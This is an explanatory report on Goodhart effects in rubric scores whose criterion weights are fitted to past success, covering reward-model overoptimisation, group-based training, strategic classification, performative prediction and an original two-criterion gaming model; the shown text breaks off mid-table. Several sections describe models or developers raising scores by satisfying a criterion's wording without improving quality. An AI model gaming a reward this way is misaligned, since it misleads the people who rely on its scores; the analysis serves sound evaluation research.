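# Goodhart effects in evaluation criteria weighted by their correlation with success

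## How criteria are weighted by success, and why optimisation can undo the weights

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or a program uses to grade a response. Each criterion is one property that the grader checks, such as whether the response cites sources or answers the question. Developers of language models use rubrics to compare models and to train them, and both uses require someone to decide how much each criterion counts. Developers can base these weights on past results. If responses that cited sources turned out well more often than responses that did not, they give "cites sources" a large weight and update it periodically as new results arrive.

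Each criterion's weight is based on its correlation with success in answers that nobody had yet shaped to earn the score. Once models or their developers work to raise the score, that correlation can weaken, disappear or change sign. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed something similar in monetary policy in the 1970s. There is little research on weights that are fitted to success and later refitted. Most of the relevant studies weight their criteria in some other way, so interpreting their results requires knowing where the weights came from.

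### From graded answers to weights

Rubrics mostly turn into a single number in the same manner. A judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here v₁ is the judge's verdict on criterion 1, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a variant with negative weights for behaviour a response should avoid. This variant divides the sum by the total of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

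A system with outcome-fitted weights puts a loop around this sum:

1. Grade a stock of past responses on every criterion.
2. Record which responses succeeded. Success is whatever the developer can observe, such as code that passed its tests or an answer that a user accepted.
3. Estimate each weight from how the criterion went along with success.
4. Use the weighted score to rank models or to train one.
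5. Gather new responses, and their outcomes, while the score is in use.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new data. This is re-estimation.

Step 3 can be done in several ways. The simplest is to subtract the success rate among responses that do not meet a criterion from the rate among those that do. A regression compares many criteria at once, so that each coefficient reflects one property with the others held constant. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses weights of this kind.

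Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, fitted weights to success more directly. They studied coding agents, which are language models that carry out a software task over many steps, and wanted to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the final code would pass its tests. A stronger "teacher" model wrote the criteria and proposed weights. The researchers then searched for the weights that most often scored a successful attempt above a failed one. On 3,410 pairs of attempts held back from the fitting, the teacher's weights ordered 66.41% correctly and the fitted weights 72.88%, compared with 50% by chance. They fitted the weights before training began, so their design covers the loop only as far as step 4.

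A discrimination weight measures how well a criterion separates the responses being compared, whether or not the criterion tracks success. A criterion separates responses well when half of them meet it, and not at all when they all do. Yao and colleagues calculate a quantity of this type, the gap between the highest and lowest score on a criterion within a group of attempts, but they use it to discard groups with too little variation rather than to set weights.

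An importance weight records a person's or a model's judgement of how much a criterion matters. One hybrid, *MetaRubric* (2026), starts from importance classes and then, at the end of each training stage, shifts weight towards the criteria that the current model fails. This re-estimates the weights, but without using success in past data.

### Why anyone would fit weights to outcomes

Equal weights are common and easily produce misleading scores. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France, with equal weight on correctness, a heading and a friendly closing line. An answer that correctly gives Paris but has neither of the other features scores one third, while a wrong answer that has both scores two thirds. Overlapping criteria also distort scores. In their other example, a thin answer makes one recommendation, and three criteria all describe that recommendation,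 so the answer gets credit for it three times. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same weakness in training, where a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

Experts can set the weights by hand instead. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work tasks and half for command-line tasks. For each task, a panel of five voted on whether each criterion was essential. The researchers converted the votes into a ratio from −1 (nobody thinks it essential) to +1 (everybody does), then computed the rank correlation between those ratios and the sizes of the experts' weights.

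Twelve rubrics dropped out because the panel gave every criterion the same ratio, so the criteria could not be ranked. Among the other 48, the average correlation was positive but low, at +0.195. It was negative in 10 of them, which gave more credit for things the panel thought less necessary. On average across the rubrics, a response that failed one criterion the panel considered essential but satisfied everything else could, in the worst case, keep 95% of its score.

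The "panel", however, consisted of five personas that the language model GPT-5.5 generated for each task. The study therefore measured disagreement between human experts and simulated ones, and neither ranking is based on outcomes. Five votes allow only six possible ratios, so ties are frequent and the correlation for any single rubric is rough. The result is good evidence that experts' weights are open to dispute, but weaker evidence that the experts were wrong.

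Yang and colleagues propose to get better weights without outcomes, by a method they call Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW). A language model looks at two criteria at a time and decides which matters more for the prompt. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The preferred criterion receives a fixed ratio against the other, say 3 to 1, while a tie counts as 1 to 1. All these ratios go into a matrix, and the matrix's principal eigenvector supplies the weights, which are the set of numbers that best fits the comparisons taken together. If the comparisons contradict one another too badly, the model makes them again. Suppose that in the Paris case correctness beats both the heading and the closing line, and those two tie. A ratio of 3 then gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. (With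 a ratio of 2 the two answers would draw.)

They tested ICW on six collections of paired responses, each pair labelled with the preferred one. ICW picked the preferred response more often than equal weights did on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Its lead over the best rival method was much smaller, at 0.2 to 1.3 points. They chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each collection, so the smallest of those leads may not mean much. They also concede that the model may not know enough to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare.

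That concession sums up the case for using outcomes. A judgement of importance is only as good as whoever makes it, and data can correct a bad one. Yao and colleagues found that their teacher model usually picked sensible criteria but could give too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the task's central point of failure. They needed recorded test results to correct this.

### How a score becomes pressure on a model

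Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that assigns a reward to each response a model produces and makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

The reward often comes from a reward model. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and train a separate model to score the preferred response higher. The reward model learns whatever properties went along with approval, so in effect it holds weights fitted to outcomes, but neither the criteria nor their weights are written down. Researchers commonly check such a reward against a gold score, a more trusted score that they keep out of training. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score in these experiments rises at first, peaks and then falls.

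In reinforcement learning from rubrics, a judge scores each response against a list of criteria, and the weighted sum of those scores is the reward. Although the weights are explicit, the model can still drift during training towards answers that satisfy the wording of a criterion and little else.

In group-based training, usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a response's reward is judged relative to others in its group. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and the procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward (GRPO usually also divides by the group's spread). Training then makes responses above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If four answers are alike except that one cites sources, and citing has a weight of 0.4, the citing answer scores 0.3 above the average and the other three 0.1 below it, so training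 pushes the model towards citing. Once all four cite, the criterion adds the same amount to each reward and has no further effect.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 past answers. Of the 50 that cite sources, 40 are good, compared with 20 of the 50 that don't. Because the success rate is 40 percentage points higher for answers that cite sources, the developer gives citing a large weight. Sources are then added to the 30 bad answers that lacked them, but the quality of those answers doesn't change.

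| | Good | Bad | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: with sources | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Before: without sources | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| After: with sources | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| After: without sources | 20 | 0 | 100% |

In both periods, 60 out of 100 answers are good. The share that cites sources has risen from 50% to 80%, so the optimised proxy score has risen with no gain in quality. The correlation between citing and success has gone from +0.41 to −0.41. Adding sources to just 17 of the 30 answers is enough to spoil the weight, because answers that cite then do very slightly worse than those that do not.

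How the weight changes depends on its kind. An outcome-fitted weight changes sign at the next re-estimation, as a 40-point advantage becomes a 50-point penalty, so removing sources now raises the score even for the 40 good answers that had them all along. If the developer measures discrimination by the variance of the yes-or-no verdicts, the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which does not reveal the problem with quality. An importance weight stays the same and keeps rewarding citations in all 80 answers, even though a citation now indicates less than it did.

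This example depends heavily on the assumption that adding sources changed nothing else. If looking for sources instead exposed mistakes, and 15 of the 30 bad answers became good as a result, 75 answers would now be good, which is a real improvement. The correlation would still be negative, because answers with sources would succeed 69% of the time and those without would succeed 100% of the time. A reversed correlation shows that behaviour has changed and that the old weight no longer describes the data. It does not by itself show gaming, which means raising the score on a criterion without the improvement in quality that the criterion was meant to indicate.

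### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned blog repost of what reads as Goodhart's own account, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks began to use a measure of the money supply to steer inflation, and each tended to choose the measure whose relationship with nominal incomes had so far been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

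The banks' choice of target was very close to outcome-fitted weighting, since they picked it on its record. Some of the decline in the relationship would have happened without any pressure on the target, because the best of several noisy past relationships will usually look worse afterwards. The account describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, and the citation example can illustrate each of them.

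Suppose the developer keeps only the 50 original answers with sources. Ten of them are bad. This is the **regressional** effect, in which selecting on a proxy also selects cases where the proxy and the goal differ. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the highest-scoring responses are ahead partly by luck. Every imperfect proxy has this problem. An online commentary, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this does not feel like something the original law was about. The example gives the objection some support, because nobody has changed an answer and the 40-point gap in the original data is still there.

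An **extremal** Goodhart effect requires a criterion that can take extreme values, such as a count of sources rather than a yes-or-no check. In this example, past answers had between zero and six sources, and those with more tended to be better. Training pushes the count to forty, and the reader can no longer find the answer among the references. The fitted relationship may have been too simple from the start, missing a bend beyond the range of the old data, or a different relationship may hold past some point. Re-estimating the relationship has a fair chance of helping here, because the new data include answers with forty sources.

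Citing sources may correlate with quality because careful research produces both. If a developer then attaches references to every answer without doing the research, citations stop tracking quality, which is a causal Goodhart effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same argument about length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a less obvious version, in which the developer acts on the shared cause by making every answer rest on careful research. Quality may well rise, but the remaining differences between answers then come from other factors, which citations do little to measure.

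In the **adversarial** case, a second party with its own aims does the optimising. A company that wants a high place on a leaderboard learns that citations count and adds them to its 30 bad answers. The resulting table is identical to the one above, but the actor and the motive are different. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known illustration is the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. According to the online commentary, this category is too broad to be of much use, and it does include any of the other mechanisms when another party triggers them.

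How much someone games a criterion depends on its weight. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people face a published formula and can alter their own data at a cost. With quadratic costs, the amount by which each person inflates a property equals its weight divided by a cost factor, so doubling the weight doubles the manipulation. Work on strategic classification studies similar interactions between someone who publishes a scoring rule and people who adapt to it. When weights are fitted to outcomes, the criterion with the best record of predicting success receives the largest weight and, where gaming costs are equal, attracts the most gaming.

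## What mathematical models predict when weights are re-estimated

The simplest models leave out re-estimation and assume that nobody reacts to being scored. An evaluator applies one fixed proxy score to many candidates and keeps those with the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy score as

M = G + error

where G is the quality actually wanted and the error is everything else that moves the score. They take M as given, so its weights could come from past outcomes or from somebody's judgement. They then ask whether M still goes along with G among the candidates that survive a strict selection.

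### Why the tail of the error matters

The prediction depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. An error ten times the typical size practically never happens under a normal distribution, but under a power law it may be only a thousand times rarer than a typical error, so a large pool of candidates will contain some errors that large.

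El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the result for several pairs of distributions, assuming at first that error and quality are independent.

| Quality | Error | Among the very highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly; average quality keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero; average quality levels off |
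| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; average quality rises, then falls back to where it began |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than quality | Correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law, thicker tail than quality | Correlation eventually turns negative |

They call a Goodhart effect weak when the correlation among the top candidates drops to about zero, so that further selection is useless. They call it strong when the correlation turns negative and further selection does harm.

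An error unrelated to quality can produce a negative correlation between score and quality among successful candidates. Suppose that a candidate's score is quality plus error, that quality runs from 0 to 1, that passing requires a score of 3, and that the density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size. A candidate of quality 0 needs an error of at least 3, and a candidate of quality 1 needs at least 2. Under this power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by half the threshold. Successful candidates of quality 0 therefore have an average score of 4.5, while those of quality 1 average only 4. Selecting the top scorers from this group will tend to pick the worse candidates.

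El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective an evaluator should be. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, the evaluator should keep about half of them. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. These figures apply to errors with thick tails. Normal errors produce no such limit, and in one of the paper's numerical cases, where quality and error both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in four million. An evaluator therefore can't infer much from a high correlation in past data without some knowledge of the tail, and past data contain few of the extreme cases that would reveal it.

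They also simulated a simple recommender system. They sampled 100,000 versions of an algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that scored highest on it achieved only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They call this result suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right because the simulation had only one invented user.

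A rubric made of yes-or-no criteria has a score between 0 and 1, so the score cannot become extreme, unlike a count of sources or the output of a reward model. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if some candidates are catastrophically bad, the gap between their score and their quality is enormous even when the score is ordinary. This gap, the error, is then no longer independent of quality, and most of the theorems stop applying. The exception is a worst case they built for this situation, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

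Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two families of distributions. In the first, quality and error are both normal and may be correlated. The correlation between score and quality among the top candidates still falls to zero, but average quality keeps rising as long as quality varies more than the error does. They call this benign. (They also redefine the older terms: "weak" now means that average quality stays stuck below its maximum, and "strong" that it falls to its minimum.) For each point by which the evaluator raises a high bar, average quality rises by

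(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance.

This formula also covers outcome-fitted weights. Least squares, the usual way to fit them, leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the score, so c equals −b. The fraction is then exactly 1, and raising the bar by one point raises the average quality of the survivors by one point. A developer can therefore select on fitted weights as strictly as he likes without doing harm, unless the distributions have thick tails instead of being normal, or someone reacts to the selection.

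In the second family, quality is exponential and the error has a thick tail, with the largest errors falling mostly on the worst candidates. Average quality drops to zero as the bar rises, and it drops faster when the error's tail is thinner. If the bar is ten times the smallest possible error, average quality is roughly 1/100 with a tail exponent of 3 and 1/1,000 with an exponent of 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this dependence between error and quality, so the example proves only that such a reversal can happen. They give no results for dependent errors when quality also has a thick tail.

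### When the candidates respond

Real candidates can change what they submit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents would soon have "an attic full of unread books". The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and can alter his features at a cost, which he does only if acceptance is worth more to him than that cost. Jury wants each decision to match what Contestant's original features deserved.

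Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it and replies. Jury, which moves first, does best by choosing the rule that works well after the reply. Suppose a school wants families with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to any family. The school should set the bar at 160. Families with more than 100 books will buy any they still need and get in, and the rest will find it too expensive. The decisions are then correct, but some families that already had more than 100 books have had to buy books they did not want.

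Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find such rules when the cost function is separable, which roughly means that each state has a number and the effort of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers. In the linear case, the rule weights each feature by how hard it is to change, and past outcomes are used only to set the threshold. This is nearly the reverse of outcome-fitted weighting, which gives a large weight to a feature that is easy to change if it has predicted outcomes very well.

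Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set the cost of each change by hand, treating links as hard for a spammer to remove, for example, and words as easy to add. The method beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed the rule even slightly, including when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, the spammers' responses were simulated from a similar cost formula, and the method depends on knowing roughly what each change costs. The researchers also prove that, for arbitrary cost functions, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

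*A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2024) reproduces a public policy case in which a government used a poverty index with a fixed cut-off to decide who qualified for welfare. When the government chose the index, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Within a decade, the whole peak had moved to the qualifying side of the cut-off.

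### Refitting until the weights stop changing

Few developers know how hard each criterion is to game, and refitting the weights to new data is much easier than finding out. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when developers refit repeatedly. In the paper's terms, a prediction is performative if using it changes the data. In each round, the developer fits the model's parameters to the data that the previous version produced. For a rubric, this means re-estimating the weights that were fitted to outcomes.

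Either a *stable* model or an *optimal* one could count as success. A stable model is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so refitting returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on data gathered after the reaction to it.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. The coin has a visible mark, +1 or −1, which shifts the chance of heads up or down by 0.2, an illustrative value. Publishing a prediction shifts the chance further in the direction of the prediction, by 0.2 (also illustrative) times the model's slope. With these values, their formulas give a slope of 0.2 for a model fitted before anything is published. Repeated refitting settles at 0.25, but the lowest error comes at 0.33. The optimum is steeper here because the predictions partly fulfil themselves, whereas gaming pushes the optimum towards a shallower slope.

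Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss, the error the developer minimises, curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated refitting converges to that model if this factor is below 1. If ε reaches γ/β, refitting never settles in some cases. In the paper's simplest example of this failure, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Refitting then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, although a constant prediction of one half would be optimal.

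Another of their theorems is the best formal argument for re-estimation. Under similar conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most a constant times ε/γ. If people react only weakly to the weights, a developer who keeps refitting ends up close to an optimal model, even without knowing people's motives or how hard it is for them to change their behavior.

A simulation tested the theory on credit records of 18,357 people, with simulated applicants who could alter three of ten features. Refitting converged within a few rounds when the applicants responded weakly, but did not converge when they responded strongly. Only the weakest response, ε = 0.01, met the condition for guaranteed convergence. Moving the parameters a single step each round, instead of refitting fully, also converged for weak responses, although none of the settings met that procedure's own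 condition. A system that violates these conditions may therefore still converge.

### A model with two criteria

The following model, which is original to this report, applies the same reasoning to a rubric with two criteria, substance and style.

Quality has mean 0 and variance 1 across systems. Each system's substance score is its quality plus noise of variance 1, and its style score is its quality plus noise of variance 0.25. Before anyone games the scores, style is the better indicator. A least-squares fit of quality on the two scores gives substance a weight of 1/6 and style a weight of 2/3, and the expected squared error is 0.17. Guessing the average for every system would give an error of 1.00.

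Once the developer uses these weights, system i raises its style score by b × gᵢ, where b is the current weight on style and gᵢ is the system's gaming ability. Gaming ability is independent of quality and has a variance of 9. The developer subtracts the average increase, so only the differences between systems matter. At a weight of 2/3, gaming adds a variance of 4 to the style score, sixteen times the original noise variance. The error rises to 1.94, which is larger than the error from ignoring the rubric and guessing the average for every system.

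Re-estimation corrects this, but too much. If the style weight in use was b, the new least-squares weight on style is

1 / (1.5 + 18b²)

and substance gets half of whatever remains of 1. Starting from 0.67, the style weight falls to 0.11. At that weight hardly any system bothers to game, so in the next round's data style is a good indicator again, and the developer raises its weight to 0.59. The systems go back to gaming, and the weight drops to 0.13. The swings narrow for a while and then settle into a permanent alternation between 1/2 and 1/6.

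| Policy | Style weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no gaming | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Original weights, with gaming | 0.67 | 1.94 |
| Re-estimate every round (long run) | 0.50 and 0.17 in turn | 0.75 and 0.36 (average 0.56) |
| Ignore style | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hold the stable weight | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Commit to the best fixed weight | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Re-estimation is far better than keeping the original weights, but on average it is slightly worse than ignoring style. It also causes metric drift, a change over time in what a score means. A system whose gaming ability is one standard deviation above average gains 0.75 points from gaming in one round and 0.08 in the next, even though its quality stays the same.

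A stable weight exists at 0.31, but refitting moves away from it. If the developer starts 0.010 above the stable weight, the next fit lands about 0.011 below it, and the gap keeps growing until the weight settles into the alternation. If gaming ability has a variance of 4 instead of 9, a gap of 0.010 shrinks to about 0.009, and re-estimation converges to a style weight of about 0.38, with an error of 0.31. Re-estimation converges when the variance is below 6.75 and alternates when it is above. The original data contain no gaming, so the developer cannot tell from them which will happen. With a variance of 9, a developer who moves only halfway to each new estimate is practically at 0.31 after three rounds.

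Several assumptions produce these numbers:

- Substance cannot be gamed.
- Gaming never changes quality.
- Every system knows the weight and adapts fully before the next fit.
- The developer has unlimited data, observes quality accurately afterwards, and fits only to the latest round.
- Gaming falls when the weight falls.

The last of these assumptions matters most. It is reasonable for a company that reworks its leaderboard entry each season, but less so for a language model that learned a habit in training and is then trained further on the new evaluation weights. If the systems kept all the gaming they learned in the first round, the style weight would drop to 0.11 and stay there, with an error of 0.45. Re-estimation would then settle after one step and do better than ignoring style, but worse than committing to weights at the outset.

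### Committing to underuse a criterion

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove a general version of the last line of the table for a single feature. In their model, what the evaluator sees is

x = η + mβγ

where η is what the person would have done naturally, β is the weight on x, γ is that person's gaming ability, and m is how easy x is to manipulate in general. The style score above has the same form, with some noise added.

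Frankel and Kartik compare three evaluators. The naive one fits the weight to data from before anyone games the criterion and gets, say, β = 1. The second keeps refitting until the weight matches the estimate from the data it produces, perhaps at 0.7. The third commits to a lower weight, such as 0.6, and they prove that this evaluator has the smallest error. A new regression on the third evaluator's data would give a weight of about 0.75, but she has to keep using 0.6.

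Her total error is the information lost because gaming blurs x, plus the error from not making full use of the information that remains. At the stable weight the second part is zero, its minimum, so a small reduction in the weight adds almost nothing to it. The same reduction makes people game less, which lowers the first part straight away. In the two-criterion model, the information loss is 0.345 at the stable weight, and the second part is zero. At the committed weight the information loss is 0.314 and the second part is 0.018, for a total of 0.332. A new regression at the committed weight would give a style weight of 0.37 instead of 0.26, and a team that adopted it would start to return to the alternation.

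In this example, commitment improves only slightly on the stable weight, 0.33 against 0.35. Most of the improvement comes from ending the swings, which smaller steps would also do.

Frankel and Kartik describe two related papers. Ball (2020) extends the model to several features, each with its own gaming ability, and asks how to weight them in a single score. He finds that, under certain conditions, the committed rule responds less to every feature than the stable one does. The two-criterion model differs on this point, since substance cannot be gamed there and its weight rises slightly under commitment, from 0.35 to 0.37. In Ball's main case, an intermediary sets the score and somebody else decides what to do with it. The operator of a leaderboard is in much the same position, able to fix the weights but not to control how customers read the ranking. (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built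 an estimator on a similar model and tried it in a field experiment in Kenya.)

In the other paper, Hennessy and Goodhart adjust penalised regression, which fits weights while penalising large ones, to allow for manipulation. According to Frankel and Kartik, most of their analysis concerns cases where manipulation loses no information once the evaluator accounts for it properly. This happens in the two-criterion model if every system has the same gaming ability. All the style scores then rise by the same amount, the developer subtracts it, and the error returns to 0.17. The added error comes entirely from differences in gaming ability that are unrelated to quality. If better systems could also raise their style scores more easily, gaming could make style more informative, and the developer would have less reason to reduce its weight.

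Commitment also requires market power. Frankel and Kartik note that when many banks use the same credit data, a bank that deliberately underuses them falls behind its competitors, so the market moves to the stable weight. A developer that trains its own model can commit to any weights. An evaluation company with rivals may find it harder to publish a score that its own latest data contradict.

### Who adapts faster

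All these results assume that the evaluator moves first and the others respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers will write whatever gets past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they do better to predict how it will change after training on their new messages. The slower side is the leader because it has to anticipate how the faster side will respond. Ride-sharing drivers have led a pricing algorithm in this way by logging off together, waiting for the shortage to push up fares, and logging back on.

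Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow evaluator can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, which is the committed optimum, and that a fast one reaches the equilibrium in which the people being scored lead. The theorem requires one side to adjust much faster than the other. Whether a slow evaluator reaches the committed optimum also depends on how it learns. The developer in the two-criterion model is slow, because every system has adapted before each refit, but re-estimation still leads him to the alternation. To find the committed weight of 0.26, he would have to try a weight, wait for the systems to adapt, measure the error, and move towards weights that reduce it. A regression on the latest data instead estimates which weight would be best if the systems stayed as they are.

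When an evaluator re-estimates weights faster than people adapt, the people in effect move first and the evaluator responds. Both sides prefer this equilibrium to the one in which the evaluator moves first, provided that the evaluator uses logistic regression, the true outcomes are fixed, and people want the highest predicted score. A plausible reason is that people inflate a feature less if they expect its weight to fall as soon as they inflate it.

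This would favour very frequent re-estimation, but Zrnic and colleagues treat the people being scored as a group with one joint action, like the drivers who logged off together. A single company among fifty on a leaderboard has little effect on the weights, so it has no reason to hold back in order to influence them. A developer also cannot refit the weights faster than he learns which responses succeeded.

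### When raising a criterion also raises quality

Most of these models treat every response to the weights as gaming, but some responses improve the answers, as when looking for sources exposes mistakes. To encourage such improvements, a developer needs to know which criteria cause quality. Weights fitted to outcomes don't show this, because a criterion that merely accompanies careful work can have the same weight as one that makes answers better. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) links strategic responses to causal modelling. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, place that paper in a line of research that treats responses to a rule as real changes in behaviour.

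Re-estimation can help to supply this knowledge. *Causal Feature Discovery through Strategic Modification* (2020), by Bechavod, Ligett and others, which Perdomo and colleagues cite, examines what can be learned about causes from retraining linear models. It later appeared as *Gaming Helps!*. The idea is that each change of weights is also an experiment. Suppose that average gaming ability in the two-criterion model is 3. When the style weight goes from 1/6 to 1/2, the average style score rises by one point. If average quality stays the same, style does not cause quality. If it rises by 0.4, each added point of style raises quality by 0.4 points, and style is worth rewarding even if its correlation with success has fallen. The alternation that made the score unreliable is useful here because it repeats the experiment every round.

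The developer in the model discards this evidence when he subtracts the average increase. To use it, he would have to record the average increase, along with average quality on a scale that does not change between rounds. He would also have to rule out other explanations, since systems often improve between rounds for reasons unrelated to the weights, and re-estimation usually changes many weights at once. Randomly assigning different weights to different systems would deal with both problems, though the systems' scores would not be comparable for a while.

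Even an evaluator who knows what causes success must still choose what the weights should achieve. Penn and Patty study an evaluator who commits to a rule while people decide whether to comply with a standard, which is harder for some people than for others. They find that an evaluator who cares only about accuracy may do best by rewarding *low* scores. This discourages compliance, and people are easy to classify correctly when hardly any of them comply. If people can also cheat by imitating compliance with less effort, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores. For the model without cheating, Penn and Patty give conditions on the evaluator's goals that rule out rewarding low scores, but accuracy alone does not meet them. Squared error is also a measure of accuracy, so choosing weights to minimise it does not guarantee that they will encourage better work.

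## Experiments with rewards fitted to past judgments

Researchers have fitted rubric weights for language models to exam marks, people's preferences between answers, and software test results. In some cases, they then used the fitted score to select responses or train a model, and checked the outcome against a more trusted measure. None of these experiments refitted the weights to the resulting responses. They therefore show the effect of optimising for a score fitted once, but do not test the alternation between fitting and optimising in the two-criterion model.

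### Recovering weights from marks

The simplest case is a regression on total scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe a software framework for grading with rubrics and try it on 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had marked each answer against six to eight yes-or-no criteria and had given it a total score, but the raw data do not state how many points each criterion was worth. Rao and Callison-Burch worked this out separately for each question from the equation

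total score − manual adjustment = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

where c₁ is 1 if the answer meets criterion 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Least squares picks the weights that make the squared gaps between the two sides as small as possible in total. Two answers that differ only on criterion 1 should differ in score by w₁, and with about 300 answers per question there are enough such contrasts to pin down every weight.

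For the first question, seven of the eight weights were between 0.95 and 1.03 and the eighth was 1.97, so the markers had evidently given two points for that criterion and one for each of the others. The weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores on three of the questions. On the third question they explained only 54%, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to manual adjustments and to 13 answers that received the full nine points although the markers had ticked none of the criteria. Yet every weight for that question is 1.00 or 2.00. The equation has no constant term, so it predicts a score of zero for an answer that meets no criterion, whatever the weights are. Those 13 answers therefore worsen the fit without changing the weights, and a developer who judged the weights by the fit would have trusted this set least.

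The regression recovered importance weights that somebody had already chosen. The markers computed the total from the criteria, so a near-perfect fit was expected and does not show whether a student who meets a criterion understands chemistry. The same equation would yield outcome-fitted weights if the left-hand side were a separate measure of success, such as the student's result in a later exam. Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a small language model on rubric scores, but they used different criteria, written by experts, so that run does not test the recovered weights.

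### Fitting weights to preferences

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, fitted weights to a real outcome, namely which of two answers a person preferred. They named 13 criteria, among them helpfulness, factuality, readability and enough detail, and had a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 on every one. Length in tokens was the fourteenth. They rescaled each criterion to have mean 0 and variance 1 and then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted difference into a probability:

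P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is the sum over all criteria of each criterion's weight times the difference between A's and B's scores on it. Fitting finds the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The score of any single answer is then the weighted sum of its 14 values.

The preferences came from two public collections, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of replies to forum posts, with 20,000 items sampled from each. Go and colleagues tried two judges, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. On the conversations, the two judges led to these weights, among others:

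| Criterion | Weight with GPT-3.5 scores | Weight with Flan-T5 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
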